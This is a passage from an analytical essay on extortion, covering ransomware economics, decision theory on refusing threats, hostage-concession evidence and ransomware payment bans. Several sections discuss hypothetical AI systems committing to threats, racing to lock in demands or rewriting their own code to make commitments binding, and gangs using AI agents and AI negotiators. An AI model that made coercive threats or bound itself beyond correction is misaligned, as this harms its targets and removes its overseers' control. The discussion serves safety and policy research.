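These counts come from the websites where gangs name their victims. Gangs often remove victims that pay, so part of the increase could come from fewer victims paying. Suppose gangs attack 1,000 companies in each of two years and name only those that refuse to pay. If the payment rate falls from 50% to 25%, the list grows from 500 names to 750, a 50% increase with no extra attacks. The real effect is probably smaller, because gangs also name victims before talks have ended.

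Even so, Galinkin's condition shows why attacks can keep increasing. GuidePoint's clients paid in half of 18 cases in the third quarter of 2025, with an average payment of $240,000, so an attacker could expect about $120,000 per case. A year later, about six of 29 clients paid an average of $321,000, or about $66,000 per case. These small samples cover unusually severe cases and exclude attacks that never reached a negotiation. But if they are close to typical, attackers' expected income per case fell by almost half and they still had a strong reason to attack.

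Chainalysis's totals suggest a similar decline. If the number of claimed victims rose by 50% while total payments stayed flat, income per claimed victim fell by a third. To maintain its income, a gang then has to attack more often or find richer victims. Coveware saw gangs trying both in 2025. Akira, which accounted for 34% of Coveware's cases in one quarter, attacked many mid-sized companies cheaply, asked for modest sums and got paid more often than average. Other gangs spent much more on reaching large companies, which usually refused to pay.

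The ransomware industry has also become more fragmented. According to Coveware, early gangs wrote their own software, carried out their own attacks and kept nearly all the proceeds. Later gangs recruited affiliates to carry out attacks for a share of the ransom, and paid others for network access, data storage and harassing phone calls. Profits shrank, partners fell out, and two leading gangs collapsed in 2024. GuidePoint counted 112 active groups in the third quarter of 2026, up from 76 a year earlier. Davison (2026), in *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3*, reports that the ten largest groups made up less than half of the activity tracked by Check Point, another security company.

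This fragmentation could partly explain both trends. A large gang that breaks its promises hurts its own future income, but a small gang that can change its name next month mostly hurts other gangs' income, so it has less reason to keep its word. As more small gangs join in, attacks increase and victims trust the gangs' promises less.

### Does AI make attacks cheaper?

Ransomware attackers can buy access to a victim's network from criminals who specialize in breaking in, and this part of their costs has clearly fallen. The average price dropped from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to figures from the security firm Darkweb IQ that Chainalysis published. Darkweb IQ attributes the drop to an oversupply caused by AI-assisted tools, more organized ways of obtaining access, and large numbers of stolen passwords, but it doesn't say how much is due to AI. Proven access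 to the most valuable parts of a large company's network still sells at a premium.

Lower costs hardly matter to a gang that expects $66,000 from each case, but they could matter a great deal for small victims. If one attack in five ends in a payment, a gang that spends $4,200 per attack needs an average payment above $21,000 to make a profit. If the cost falls to $1,000, the average payment only has to exceed $5,000, so companies that could never have paid $21,000 become worth attacking. GuidePoint expects this to happen, warning that AI agents now carry out parts of break-ins and that small or obscure organizations can no longer count on being too much trouble for a human attacker.

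GuidePoint's report describes an attacker who used hundreds of AI agents against servers running a print-management program. The agents broke into at least 11 organizations within 26 seconds of the campaign's launch, and the campaign hit 395 organizations in 48 countries. Breaking in is only the first step in extortion, and AI may speed up the later steps less.

Negotiation is one of those steps. Ryan and colleagues explain that older ransomware charged everyone the same small, fixed price because haggling with thousands of victims wasn't worth the effort. Reading a victim's financial records and negotiating an individual price was worthwhile only when the victim was large. Cheap AI could do the same work when the victim is small. By mid-2025, researchers had documented gangs experimenting with AI negotiators, and some gangs were already studying stolen data to make more specific threats.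 If gangs can better guess what each victim would pay, they should earn more per attack even if the same share of victims pay.

Other evidence suggests that AI had not yet transformed the business by early 2026. In Sophos's survey, 18% of attacks began with software flaws, down from 32% the year before, even though AI is good at finding such flaws. Half of the attacks began with malicious email or phishing. AI can help write those messages, but the survey doesn't show how often it did. The survey ended in March 2026, so it doesn't cover later models.

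Attacking the largest victims may even be getting more expensive. Coveware reports that a gang offered a BBC employee 15% of a future ransom in return for access to the BBC's network. Members of Silent Ransom Group walked into law offices pretending to be computer technicians. Cheaper software does little to reduce the expense of these methods, because they depend on people who take a share of the ransom or risk arrest.

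### What attackers take and what they destroy

In the running example, the threatener gains 12.5 units and nobody destroys anything. Ransomware is far more wasteful. The organizations Sophos surveyed spent an average of $1.7 million each on recovery, not counting ransoms, and about 27% of them paid a ransom. If each paid the median of $769,000, ransoms averaged roughly $207,000 per organization attacked, or 11% of the combined cost of ransom and recovery.

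The median understates what attackers collect because a few payments are very large. The average demand was $3.1 million, and organizations that disclosed both figures paid an average of 85% of the demand. If that held for everyone who paid, ransoms would come to about $720,000 per organization attacked, or 30% of the combined cost. So for every dollar attackers receive, victims lose between $2.40 and $8 more that nobody gains.

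Even that leaves out harm to customers and suppliers. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that a single attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 stopped production in several countries and did an estimated £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) of damage, about three times the total ransom payments that Chainalysis traced that year. Refusing to pay doesn't prevent the damage. The casino company MGM paid nothing after an attack in 2023 and put its losses at more than $100 million, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*.

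Attackers cause most of this damage because they have no easier way to make victims believe them. An email from a stranger threatening to shut down a factory next week would probably earn nothing, since anyone could send one. Shutting the factory down first proves that the attacker can do it. Stealing data usually disrupts less, and a sample is enough to prove the theft, but victims have become reluctant to pay for a promise not to leak it. Coveware therefore expects some gangs to return to encryption, and Sophos found that the share of attacks that encrypted data had already risen from 50% to 56% in a year.

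## Does a commitment to refuse protect the group that makes it?

Most ransomware victims now refuse to pay, but they decide after criminals have broken in. A group that committed to refusing in advance, and made sure everyone knew, might never be threatened. Restrained groups can do this too, since refusing to pay harms nobody else.

Suppose the threatener in the running example knows that the restrained group will never pay. It would then gain nothing from a threat and might lose 5 units, so it doesn't make one. If it expected the group to pay, it would demand 12.5 units.

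*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) makes this argument with a blackmailer who releases a computer virus only after predicting that the victim will pay to stop it. A victim who would refuse never encounters the virus. But once the virus is out, refusing can't undo its release. Causal decision theory, which judges an act by its effects, therefore recommends paying, and the blackmailer, foreseeing this, releases the virus. The paper concludes that a decision theory should identify the best policy instead of the best act.

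*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) proposes a theory that can justify refusing. An agent using it considers what would happen if its whole decision procedure gave a different answer. If the blackmailer predicts the agent by modeling that procedure, a different answer would also have changed the prediction, so refusing looks better than paying. The calculation requires knowing which events depend on the agent's procedure, and the paper calls working this out perhaps the theory's largest open problem. A target of extortion most needs to know whether the threat depends on its policy, because refusal prevents the threat only if it does.

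### When refusing is the better bet

Some threateners will attack a target that refuses, whatever they know about its policy. If the restrained group always refuses, it loses 30 units to these threateners and nothing to the others. If it always pays, and paying always attracts a demand of 12.5, it loses 12.5 units to either kind. Let r be the chance that the threatener it meets will act regardless. Refusal then has the lower expected loss when

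r < x/H = 12.5/30, or about 42%

Ellsberg's critical risk is the same fraction, but it applies after a threat has arrived, whereas r is the chance, before any threat arrives, of meeting a threatener who ignores the target's policy.

Suppose r is 20%. A policy of refusing loses 6 units on average, less than half of what a policy of paying loses. If a threat does arrive, it almost certainly comes from someone who ignores the group's policy, because threateners who respond to incentives don't threaten a known refuser. The group will then lose 30 units if it refuses and 12.5 if it pays, so it has to act on its policy only when paying would lose less. And if outsiders suspect that the group will give in, the threateners who do respond to incentives have a reason to threaten it.

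The limit on r depends on the demand. If the threatener would ask for just 3 units, refusing is the better policy only when r is below 10%. If the group expects to pay 12.5 units twice because the threatener will come back, the limit rises to about 83%.

An agent that keeps to its policy when the threat arrives is reasoning updatelessly, which means it does what looked best before the evidence came in. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* illustrates this with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, they ask the player for $100. On tails, they give the player $1,000, but only if they predict that the player would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average. After heads, paying only loses $100, but an updateless player still pays.

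### The threatener can commit too

The threatener can reason the same way. If it has committed to attack after any refusal, whatever the group's policy, a group that responds to incentives will pay. The table shows the outcomes when each side must choose without seeing the other's choice, with the threatener's units listed first.

| | Group will pay if the threat is binding | Group will never pay |
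|---|---|---|
| **Threatener doesn't bind itself** | 40, 60 | 40, 60 |
| **Threatener binds itself to attack** | 52.5, 47.5 | 35, 30 |

Two of these outcomes are stable, meaning neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. In one, the threatener binds itself and the group pays. In the other, the group never pays and the threatener leaves it alone. The game resembles Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other, the one who swerves loses, and both crash if neither swerves. Each side wants the other to adapt, and nothing in the table is a reason for either to do so.

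*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* objects to the view that clever agents will protect themselves by committing to a fair demand and refusing unfair ones, because that view assumes the other side will choose its policy in response. The target doesn't let its own policy depend on the threatener's, since that would leave it open to exploitation, so it shouldn't be very confident that the threatener will let its policy depend on the target's. If both sides reason updatelessly, disregarding what they could learn about each other's demands, they are playing Chicken without seeing each other's moves.

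### Why reading the other side's mind doesn't help

In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann finds no obvious solution even when each side can predict the other perfectly, as two AI systems might by reading each other's source code. A threatener has no reason to threaten if it finds "never pay" in the target's code, but the target has a good reason to pay if it finds "always attack after a refusal" in the threatener's code. Reading the code doesn't settle which side should have written its program to give way. If each program waits to find out what the other will do, they may never reach a decision.

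When only one side can predict the other, the worse predictor may have the advantage. Suppose an AI system can predict a group of humans perfectly, but they can't see into it. If the humans commit to never giving in, the system will predict this and can adapt. The humans can't verify a commitment by the system to attack, so that commitment influences them less. Baumann compares the humans' position to having the first move. Their advantage disappears if the system doesn't adapt.

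Formal work on prediction has sometimes set this possibility aside. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate another before moving. The paper assumes that the simulating player always responds to what it learns in the way that serves it best, so it never carries out a threat that would leave it worse off. The paper acknowledges that this assumption limits how widely its results apply. In a survey of related research, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that simulation can produce cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but can also make players worse off by enabling new threats.

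Better ways of making commitments can also help extorters as well as their targets. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that if AI agents can bind themselves to keep promises, they may also be able to commit to carrying out threats. Even a binding promise can help an extorter, since victims pay more readily when they trust it.

### Commitment races

If the side that commits first gets its way, both sides have a reason to commit quickly. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes agents that care only about the consequences of their actions as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and yield to anyone whose threat is credible. Such an agent wants to commit before it learns what its rival has committed to. The agent that commits first is the one whose commitment the other has to take as given, which need not be the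 one that acts earlier in time.

Both sides can win a race like this, with terrible results. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of something they both want. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before discovering that their claims add up to 120%.

This can happen even if neither side is greedy. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but one counts any demand for more than Nash's solution as bullying, while the other uses a rival formula. When they meet years later, they are locked into a war. Similarly, the restrained group in the running example might regard any loss from its 60 units as extortion, while the threatener thinks Nash's theory entitles it to 52.5. Their claims add up to 112.5 units when only 100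 exist, and each can sincerely believe it is only defending itself.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may not see this coming, because they are tempted to commit before they have thought the matter through, when they may be less wise than they later become. An AI system may also be able to bind itself far more firmly than a person can, by altering its own code. He is not certain that the problem is serious. He hopes that any system foolish enough to fall into it would be too foolish to do much damage, but he doesn't want to rely on that.

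In a reply to *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an updateless agent can learn anything safely, because it reacts to news in the way its earlier self would have wanted. He therefore disputes that such agents would rush to commit for fear of learning too much. The post's author agrees, but says that the earlier self still has to decide which news should affect the agent's actions. If the agent lets its demand depend on its rival's, it will avoid some wars but invite some exploitation. Agents with different initial beliefs will weigh these dangers differently, so two of them can still fight.

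This argument doesn't assume that either agent is stupid, and greater intelligence may not remove the problem. Agents that get better at coordinating may also get better at finding ways to take a little more than their share.

 

A third party makes the question more complicated. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) gives an example in which the order of commitments determines whether a player can answer a threat with one of its own.

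The remedies proposed so far are partial. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) suggested that a superintelligent system (ASI) could escape its rival's influence by not simulating the rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days, the author found a potentially fatal flaw, and now hopes only that the proposal would keep a small overlap between two demands from causing a disaster. Another idea is a compulsory delay during which either side can withdraw its commitment after seeing the other's, though this may start a new race over who withdraws.

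### Refusing most of the time

Yudkowsky has also suggested a policy between always paying and never paying. It comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and another, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who considers $5 fair could reject anything less, but would then get nothing whenever the offer was unfair.

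Yudkowsky's responder accepts some unfair offers at random. An offer of $4 would leave the proposer with $6, so the responder accepts it slightly less than five times in six. The proposer then averages slightly less than the $5 that a fair offer would have earned. By the same reasoning, the responder accepts an offer of $1 slightly less than five times in nine.

The same method works for threats. Suppose the restrained group gives in with probability g, and the threatener attacks whenever it refuses. The threatener gains x when the group gives in and loses c when it doesn't. Threatening doesn't pay as long as

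g × x < (1 − g) × c

which means that g must be below c/(c + x). In the running example, this is 5/17.5, or 2/7. A group that gives in slightly less than two times in seven deters a threatener who responds to incentives just as well as a group that never gives in.

If the threatener ignores the policy, the group pays 12.5 units two times in seven and loses 30 units the other five times, for an average loss of 25. That is less than the 30 it would lose by always refusing, but twice what it would lose by always paying. Partial refusal is therefore better than always paying only if fewer than half of threateners ignore the policy. For total refusal, the share must be below 42%.

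The group loses much less from the policy when the threatener would lose a lot by carrying out the threat. The table keeps the threatened harm at 30 and uses the demand that Nash's model predicts for each level of the threatener's loss.

| Execution cost | Demand | Highest safe chance of giving in | Average loss if the threatener ignores the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0% | 30 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 29% | 25 |
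| 20 | 5 | 80% | 10 |

In each row, the average loss is exactly twice the demand. If the threatener loses nothing by carrying out the threat, partial refusal becomes total refusal. At the other extreme is a game of Chicken in which a driver gets 2 points for cooperating, 5 for forcing the other to swerve, and −100 for a crash. The other driver can swerve up to 97% of the time without making it worthwhile for the first to drive straight.

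### Problems with partial refusal

The group has to know how much the threatener would lose by attacking. If it believes the loss is 5 units when it is really 2, and gives in two times in seven, the threatener gains about 2 units per threat. A bluffer who never intends to attack loses nothing when refused, so any chance that the group will give in makes the bluff worthwhile. Supporters of the policy recommend always refusing when the group doesn't know the threatener's payoffs.

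Bargaining over several rounds creates another loophole. Suppose the threatener asks for 12.5 units and, if the group refuses, asks for 5 before attacking. If 5 were the only demand, the group could safely give in half the time. But if it treats the two demands separately, the threatener breaks even on the second and keeps an average profit of about 3.6 units from the first. The group can close the loophole by rejecting every later demand, but then it also rejects honest ones, such as a lower demand from a threatener who has learned that attacking would leave it worse off than it thought.

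Critics have also raised the case of a boulder rolling down a hill. A driver swerves to avoid it, because a policy of driving straight on won't change its path. A threatener therefore has a reason to seem just as impossible to influence, perhaps by sending a messenger who has no authority to negotiate. Defenders reply that drivers should treat a boulder as a threat if someone pushed it to make them swerve. That is reasonable if the driver can tell who pushed it, but a threatener will try to hide this.

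A related complaint, which is easier to answer, is that people who ignore threats will stop paying the mortgage and lose their homes. A lender repossesses a house to recover its money, and would do so even if the prospect could not influence anyone. In Elhauge's terms, the lender is giving a warning rather than making a threat.

One objection is that nobody has yet produced a formal decision theory from which all these recommendations follow. The policy also wastes little when the two sides have similar ideas of what is fair, but a great deal when their ideas differ widely. And a government would have trouble explaining to its citizens why it would use dice to decide whether to accept a devastating attack.

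### A bargaining rule that ignores weapons

Partial refusal needs some idea of a fair outcome. The coco value is a poor candidate because it rewards threats. Diffractor points out in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that using it gives everyone a reason to invent nastier ways of hurting each other.

Diffractor traces the problem to Kalai and Kalai's requirement that a player can never gain by losing an option. In Chicken, a driver whose car was built without a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent swerves. If the car had a steering wheel, the opponent could demand that the driver sometimes swerve. One possible fix is to start from what each side would do if talks failed and it weren't trying to influence the bargain. In the running example, the threatener wouldn't attack, so the split would stay at 40 and 60. But many games have several such starting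 points and no obvious way to choose among them. A commenter defended the coco value by arguing that an agent really could choose a policy of attacking if talks fail, because the policy brings a better settlement.

Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". For two players, it averages the outcomes of two imaginary negotiations, with a different side going first in each. The first side chooses an action and may then compensate the second for cooperating. The second must end up at least as well off as its best selfish response would have made it, and the first can claim whatever remains.

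If the threatener goes first and holds back, there are 100 units and the group can be sure of 60, so the threatener can claim 40. If it attacks, only 65 units are left and the group can be sure of 30, so the threatener can claim 35 and does better to hold back. If the group goes first, it has to leave the threatener 40 and can claim 60. Both negotiations end with 40 for the threatener and 60 for the group, so the threatener gains nothing from the weapon, whereas the coco value would give it 52.5. Diffractor proved that the ROSE value never changes when players are given ways to destroy one another's payoffs at no loss to themselves.

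That proof covers only harm that a player inflicts whatever the other side does, so it doesn't apply to extortion, which always involves a conditional threat. Suppose the threatener can build a device that attacks unless the group hands over 20 units. When the threatener goes first, the group's best response is to hand them over and keep 40, because refusing would leave it with 30. The threatener then gets 60. When the group goes first, it keeps 60 and the threatener gets 40. Each side averages 50 across the two cases, so the threatener gains 10 units on average from being able to make the threat.

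Diffractor considers this a large improvement, because the reward depends on what the threatener takes and not directly on how much harm it could do. Doubling the weapon's power would make no difference to a demand for 20 units. But a more powerful weapon can support a larger demand. Even the original weapon could support a demand for almost 30 units, and the ROSE value would then give the threatener almost 55, more than the coco value does. Diffractor left open whether any rule can deal better with conditional threats. No rule can protect a group from a threatener that won't accept the rule, and a threatener with a powerful weapon will prefer one that rewards weapons.

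### What favors the target

Refusal works best when the target commits first. If the threatener has already wired its weapon to go off after a refusal, a new policy of refusing can't influence the decision to wire it. Baumann suggests that a potential target announce publicly that it will never give in, so that giving in would damage its credibility. The announcement also makes the policy easier to observe.

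A threatener that hasn't heard of the policy is as dangerous as one that ignores it. Suppose 20% of threateners would act regardless, and 30% of the rest don't know that the group refuses. The policy then fails to deter 44% of threateners. By refusing, the group loses 13.2 units on average, slightly more than it would lose by paying.

If threateners can't tell refusers from payers, a target's safety depends on what other targets do. Suppose 40% of targets refuse and the rest pay 12.5 units. A threatener that commits to attacking every refuser still gains an average of 5.5 units per target, so it threatens everyone and attacks those who refuse. The threatener does better to leave all targets alone only if more than five in seven refuse. Below that level, a lone refuser is attacked for following a policy that mainly helps others.

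For the commitment to protect the group, the threatener must also care about what it would lose by attacking. A threatener that wants only a larger share of whatever survives has a reason to attack even if it knows that the group will never give in.

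## Has refusing to pay reduced extortion in practice?

A target facing a threat may do better by paying, even if all targets would be better off with a general policy of refusing. In the running example, the restrained group would lose 30 units in an attack, so paying 12.5 saves it 17.5. But the payment also helps the threatener make its next threat and shows others that threats work. If it leads to more than 1.4 further payments of 12.5 units by other targets, those targets together lose more than the first one saved.

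The 1.4 includes indirect effects. If each payment leads directly to an average of 0.6 more, each of those leads to another 0.6, and so on, the total comes to 1.5 further payments. Paying can therefore do more harm than good even when each payment directly causes fewer than one other on average.

A target that pays bears little of this harm, so it may pay even if it wishes everyone else would refuse. Governments have tried to solve this problem by pledging never to make concessions to kidnappers and, more recently, by banning ransomware payments.

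### Why governments break their pledges

Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not to Bargain*, asked when a government should commit itself to never negotiating with hostage-takers. In their model, the government first decides how much to spend on security, which affects the chance that a kidnapping will fail. The terrorists then decide whether to attempt one. As Sandler and Arce (2003) explain in *Terrorism & game theory*, a pledge works as intended only under strong conditions:

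- The terrorists believe the pledge.
- The government knows in advance what refusing will cost it.
- The terrorists gain nothing from a kidnapping unless they win concessions.
- The government spends enough on security to make kidnappings fail.

Sandler and Arce consider all of these doubtful in practice. A government may sincerely intend to refuse, but it doesn't know whom the kidnappers will capture. Suppose a kidnapping costs the kidnappers 1 unit and a concession is worth 12.5 units to them. If they see a 10% chance of capturing someone so important that the government will give in, their expected return is 1.25 units, which is more than the kidnapping costs them.

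Governments known for refusing hostage-takers' demands have given in, or tried to. In 1974, Israel was ready to release prisoners in return for schoolchildren held hostage in Maalot. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to free Americans held in Lebanon. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, recalls that the kidnappers released some hostages as the arms arrived, but that more people were kidnapped.

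Lapan and Sandler's analysis suggests that a government has to restrict its freedom to give in, perhaps through a constitutional amendment or a heavy penalty for breaking its pledge not to pay. Even that would not deter kidnappers who want something other than concessions. In the example, a kidnapping that brings more than 1 unit of publicity is worth attempting even if the government never pays. Jenkins adds that terrorists have used hostages as shields against bombing, and have made demands they knew a government would reject so that they could blame it for the hostages' deaths.

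### What kidnapping records show

The American policy of making no concessions to terrorists grew out of an answer President Nixon gave at a press conference in March 1973. The Palestinian group Black September had taken diplomats hostage in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of the man who had killed Senator Robert Kennedy. Nixon said that the United States would not give in to blackmail, and within hours the group killed two Americans and a Belgian. The policy has never stopped families, employers or other governments from making concessions, so people who kidnap Americans have often had some hope of payment.

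The strongest evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping comes from Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They compared three groups of countries: the United States and the United Kingdom, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries with a reputation for making concessions, such as France, Germany and Italy. Eight of the ten are also EU members, so the last two groups overlap. They modeled kidnappings of each group's citizens as random events around an underlying monthly rate, allowed that rate to jump at dates suggested by the data, and estimated how it responds when kidnappers win concessions.

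*Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) found that kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more from 1978 to 2013. The 87% is the estimated increase that the United States and the United Kingdom avoided by mostly refusing to make concessions. It doesn't mean that kidnappings of their citizens fell. In Horner (2016), *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, Sandler says that Americans will be the main target whatever their government does, but that concessions would make matters worse.

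Jenkins gives the share of kidnappings in the study that ended with a concession:

| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| EU, excluding British | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| The ten conceding countries | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Brandt and colleagues estimate that concessions raised the kidnapping rate by 72% in the ten conceding countries after 2008. If there would otherwise have been 100 kidnappings, there were 172, and at the rate in the table about 41 of them ended with a concession. That is about 1.8 extra kidnappings per concession, compared with 1.4 in the running example. Sandler's own summary is lower, at about one new hostage for each one freed. The comparison with the running example is rough, because most of the extra kidnappings ended without a concession and being kidnapped is very different from losing money.

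New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) examined 1,185 Westerners taken hostage abroad since 2001 and found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. Americans were the largest group, at 225, and the others included 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons.

These totals can't show that refusal has no effect, because they don't account for how many people from each country were in dangerous places. If three times as many Americans as French people were at risk, for example, each American was about half as likely as each French person to become a hostage.

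The data are also sparse. Jenkins counts an average of eight kidnappings of Americans a year between 1970 and 2016, so a few large incidents can distort a comparison. Sources also disagree about the number of victims. Horner reports 84 American victims since 2001. New America reports 225, but its count includes hostages taken by pirates and covers three more years.

Another reason national policies may make little difference is that jihadist groups often seem to seize whoever is available and may not know a hostage's nationality beforehand, according to a 2015 West Point study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton that Jenkins reviews. The study found no noticeable rise in kidnappings of French citizens, despite France's reputation for paying.

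But ransoms can still do harm when kidnapping is opportunistic. If kidnappers can't tell a French aid worker from a British one, a French ransom encourages them to kidnap both. A comparison between the two countries would then show no difference, even if ransoms were causing many kidnappings. Loertscher and Milton acknowledge that ransoms may lead groups to expand their operations generally. In that case, some of the harm from French payments falls on British citizens, and French citizens get some of the benefit of British refusals.

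### What refusal costs the hostages

Nationality matters much more after a kidnapping. In New America's data, jihadist groups freed 81% of hostages from EU countries other than the United Kingdom, 33% of British hostages and 25% of Americans. Fourteen of the 16 continental Europeans held by Islamic State in Syria went free, while all four Americans it held there died.

Refusal probably explains part of this difference, but jihadist groups also had other reasons to kill citizens of countries that were fighting them. France helps to partly separate these explanations, because jihadist groups were hostile to it too, but it had a reputation for paying and more of its hostages went free. After France moved toward paying less and attempting more rescues in 2010, its hostages fared worse. Twelve of the 16 French deaths in New America's data followed that change. Some hostages died during rescue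 raids or in reprisal for them, however, so the effect of paying less is hard to isolate.

A government that refuses to pay therefore exposes current hostages to a greater risk of death in order to deter later kidnappings. The evidence for the added risk is much more consistent than the evidence for deterrence.

### Arrests and ransoms

Jenkins's research began with a series of kidnappings in Latin America. In Brazil, the government released 15 prisoners for the American ambassador in 1969, 40 for the German ambassador the next year, and 70 for the Swiss ambassador soon afterwards. The concessions seem to have encouraged larger demands. In Uruguay, the government refused to negotiate, but kidnappings continued, partly because the guerrillas wanted publicity.

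In Argentina, the government refused to pay ransoms and the guerrillas turned to companies, which paid. Ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Uruguay's guerrillas needed about 30 bank robberies to collect $1 million, while Argentina's could make at least that much from one kidnapping.

By the mid-1970s, kidnappings had fallen in all three countries despite their different policies. Jenkins attributes this mainly to the governments' brutal destruction of the groups responsible. Arrests also seem to matter more than ransoms in the United States. Families of kidnap victims there routinely pay, often with the FBI's help, but criminal kidnapping for ransom is uncommon because the kidnappers are very likely to go to prison. Italy and Colombia both outlawed ransom payments for a time, with little apparent effect.

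Jenkins's evidence comes from historical comparisons, not controlled tests. He thinks the American government should not pay ransoms, but he has worked on cases in which private parties did. His evidence suggests that refusing to pay is neither necessary nor sufficient to end kidnapping. If police catch most kidnappers, the crime can be unprofitable even when victims pay.

### How insurers keep ransoms down

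Insurers offer a compromise between paying whatever kidnappers ask and refusing to pay at all. The political economist Anja Shortland describes their methods in *Kidnap* (2019). Many of these insurers work through Lloyd's of London, and they employ specialists to advise families and companies during negotiations. The specialists usually recommend a low opening offer, followed by smaller and smaller increases, so that the kidnappers believe the money is running out. The insurer repays the ransom afterwards instead of supplying the cash, and customers have to keep their policies secret, so kidnappers see only what the family or company can raise.

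An insurer has a stronger reason than a single family to keep ransoms low. If a generous payment encourages more kidnappings or larger demands, some of the later victims will be the insurer's own customers, so it will bear part of a cost that the family can ignore. Insurers at Lloyd's also share information and can put pressure on a competitor that pays too much.

In the running example, suppose negotiators reduce the payment from 12.5 units to 3. Paying then saves the target 27 units, so it does more harm than good only if it leads to more than nine further payments of that size. With a payment of 12.5 units, the threshold was 1.4 further payments. A smaller payment also gives the threatener less reason to try again.

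Clendenin argues in *No Concessions* that insurers profit from kidnapping, finance terrorists and make the American policy "toothless" by helping companies pay. Insurers can reduce each ransom and still keep kidnapping profitable. Their cover may also make companies more willing to send staff to dangerous places. Since 2015, British law has barred insurers from reimbursing ransoms paid to terrorists, but they can still cover payments to ordinary criminals.

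The same methods may work less well for ransomware. A kidnapper has to guard and feed a hostage during long negotiations, so delay puts pressure on both sides. A ransomware gang can wait at almost no expense while a factory loses money every day.

### Laws on ransomware payments

Governments have mostly applied payment bans to public bodies, which they already control.

| Place | Whom the rule covers | What it requires | Status in early December 2026 |
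|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | State agencies and local governments, including public schools | No payment to or communication with the attackers | In force |
| Florida | State agencies, counties and municipalities | No payment or other compliance with a ransom demand | In force |
| United Kingdom | Public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure | No payment | Planned |
| United Kingdom | Medium and large organizations | A report within 72 hours of discovering an attack, and another after 28 days | Planned |
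| Australia | Businesses with annual turnover above A$3 million, and operators of critical infrastructure | A report within 72 hours of making a payment | In force since May 2025 |

North Carolina passed its ban in 2021 and Florida passed one in 2022, both without an exception for emergencies. North Carolina's ban applies when attackers encrypt data and offer to unlock it, so it may not cover a threat to publish stolen files. Florida's ban covers both. Australia's law doesn't ban payment, and it exempts government bodies and smaller businesses.

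On December 3, the British government announced plans to require hospitals, councils, schools and operators of services such as power stations to refuse all ransomware demands (Cabinet Office, *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, 2026). The announcement mentions no exceptions. The measures are not yet law, but the government intends to include them in its National Security Bill.

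*UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) describes how the government scaled back its proposed reporting rules. Officials had wanted every victim to report attacks and get a license before paying. A later version would have required victims outside the ban to notify officials before paying, so the government could stop payments that broke sanctions. Under the plan announced in December, those victims would report payments only after making them.

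No published evaluation appears to isolate the effect of either American ban or of Australia's reporting duty. Mondaq's *UK government looks set to introduce ransomware payment ban and mandatory reporting* notes that many British government departments already can't pay ransoms, but calls the idea that a wider ban would deter attackers "untested".

### Would attackers go elsewhere?

A ban that protects hospitals and councils might just send attackers to other targets. Slaughter and May's *Will you have to report paying a ransom?* warns that private companies outside the British ban could face more attacks. Similar shifts have happened before. Argentina's guerrillas turned from the government to companies, and Sandler and Arce report that terrorists switched from hijacking planes to kidnapping people after airports installed metal detectors in 1973.

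Suppose a gang attacks 100 organizations a year, 30 of them public bodies. If a ban on ransom payments by public bodies leads it to attack 30 more companies instead, the public bodies are safer but the total number of attacks is the same. The gang's income might rise if companies pay more. To reduce the total, a ban has to make some attacks unprofitable without leaving equally profitable targets elsewhere.

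Critics also doubt that attackers will notice the ban. According to Martin, experts have questioned whether it would influence gangs that mostly attack whoever is vulnerable. The British government doesn't plan to publish a full list of the infrastructure operators the ban covers, and a spokesperson did not answer when asked how it would deter attackers who can't tell which victims it applies to.

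This objection weakens the first one, since attackers can't avoid banned targets if they don't know which ones they are. In that case, the ban would slightly lower the average income from all targets instead of protecting hospitals in particular. If the ban covered a tenth of victims, and those victims had previously paid as much as everyone else, income per attack would fall by 10%. A gang that had expected $66,000 from each case would still expect about $59,000, which is probably not a large enough drop to make it stop.

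### The burden on victims

A ban on paying harms the victim in order to protect others. If a hospital has no working backups, refusing to pay could mean weeks of canceled treatment. Mondaq warns that a ban could prolong disruption to essential services. The government could reduce the harm by paying for recovery, or allow ransom payments when lives are at risk. But an exception for emergencies would give attackers a reason to create them, and hospitals could again become attractive targets.

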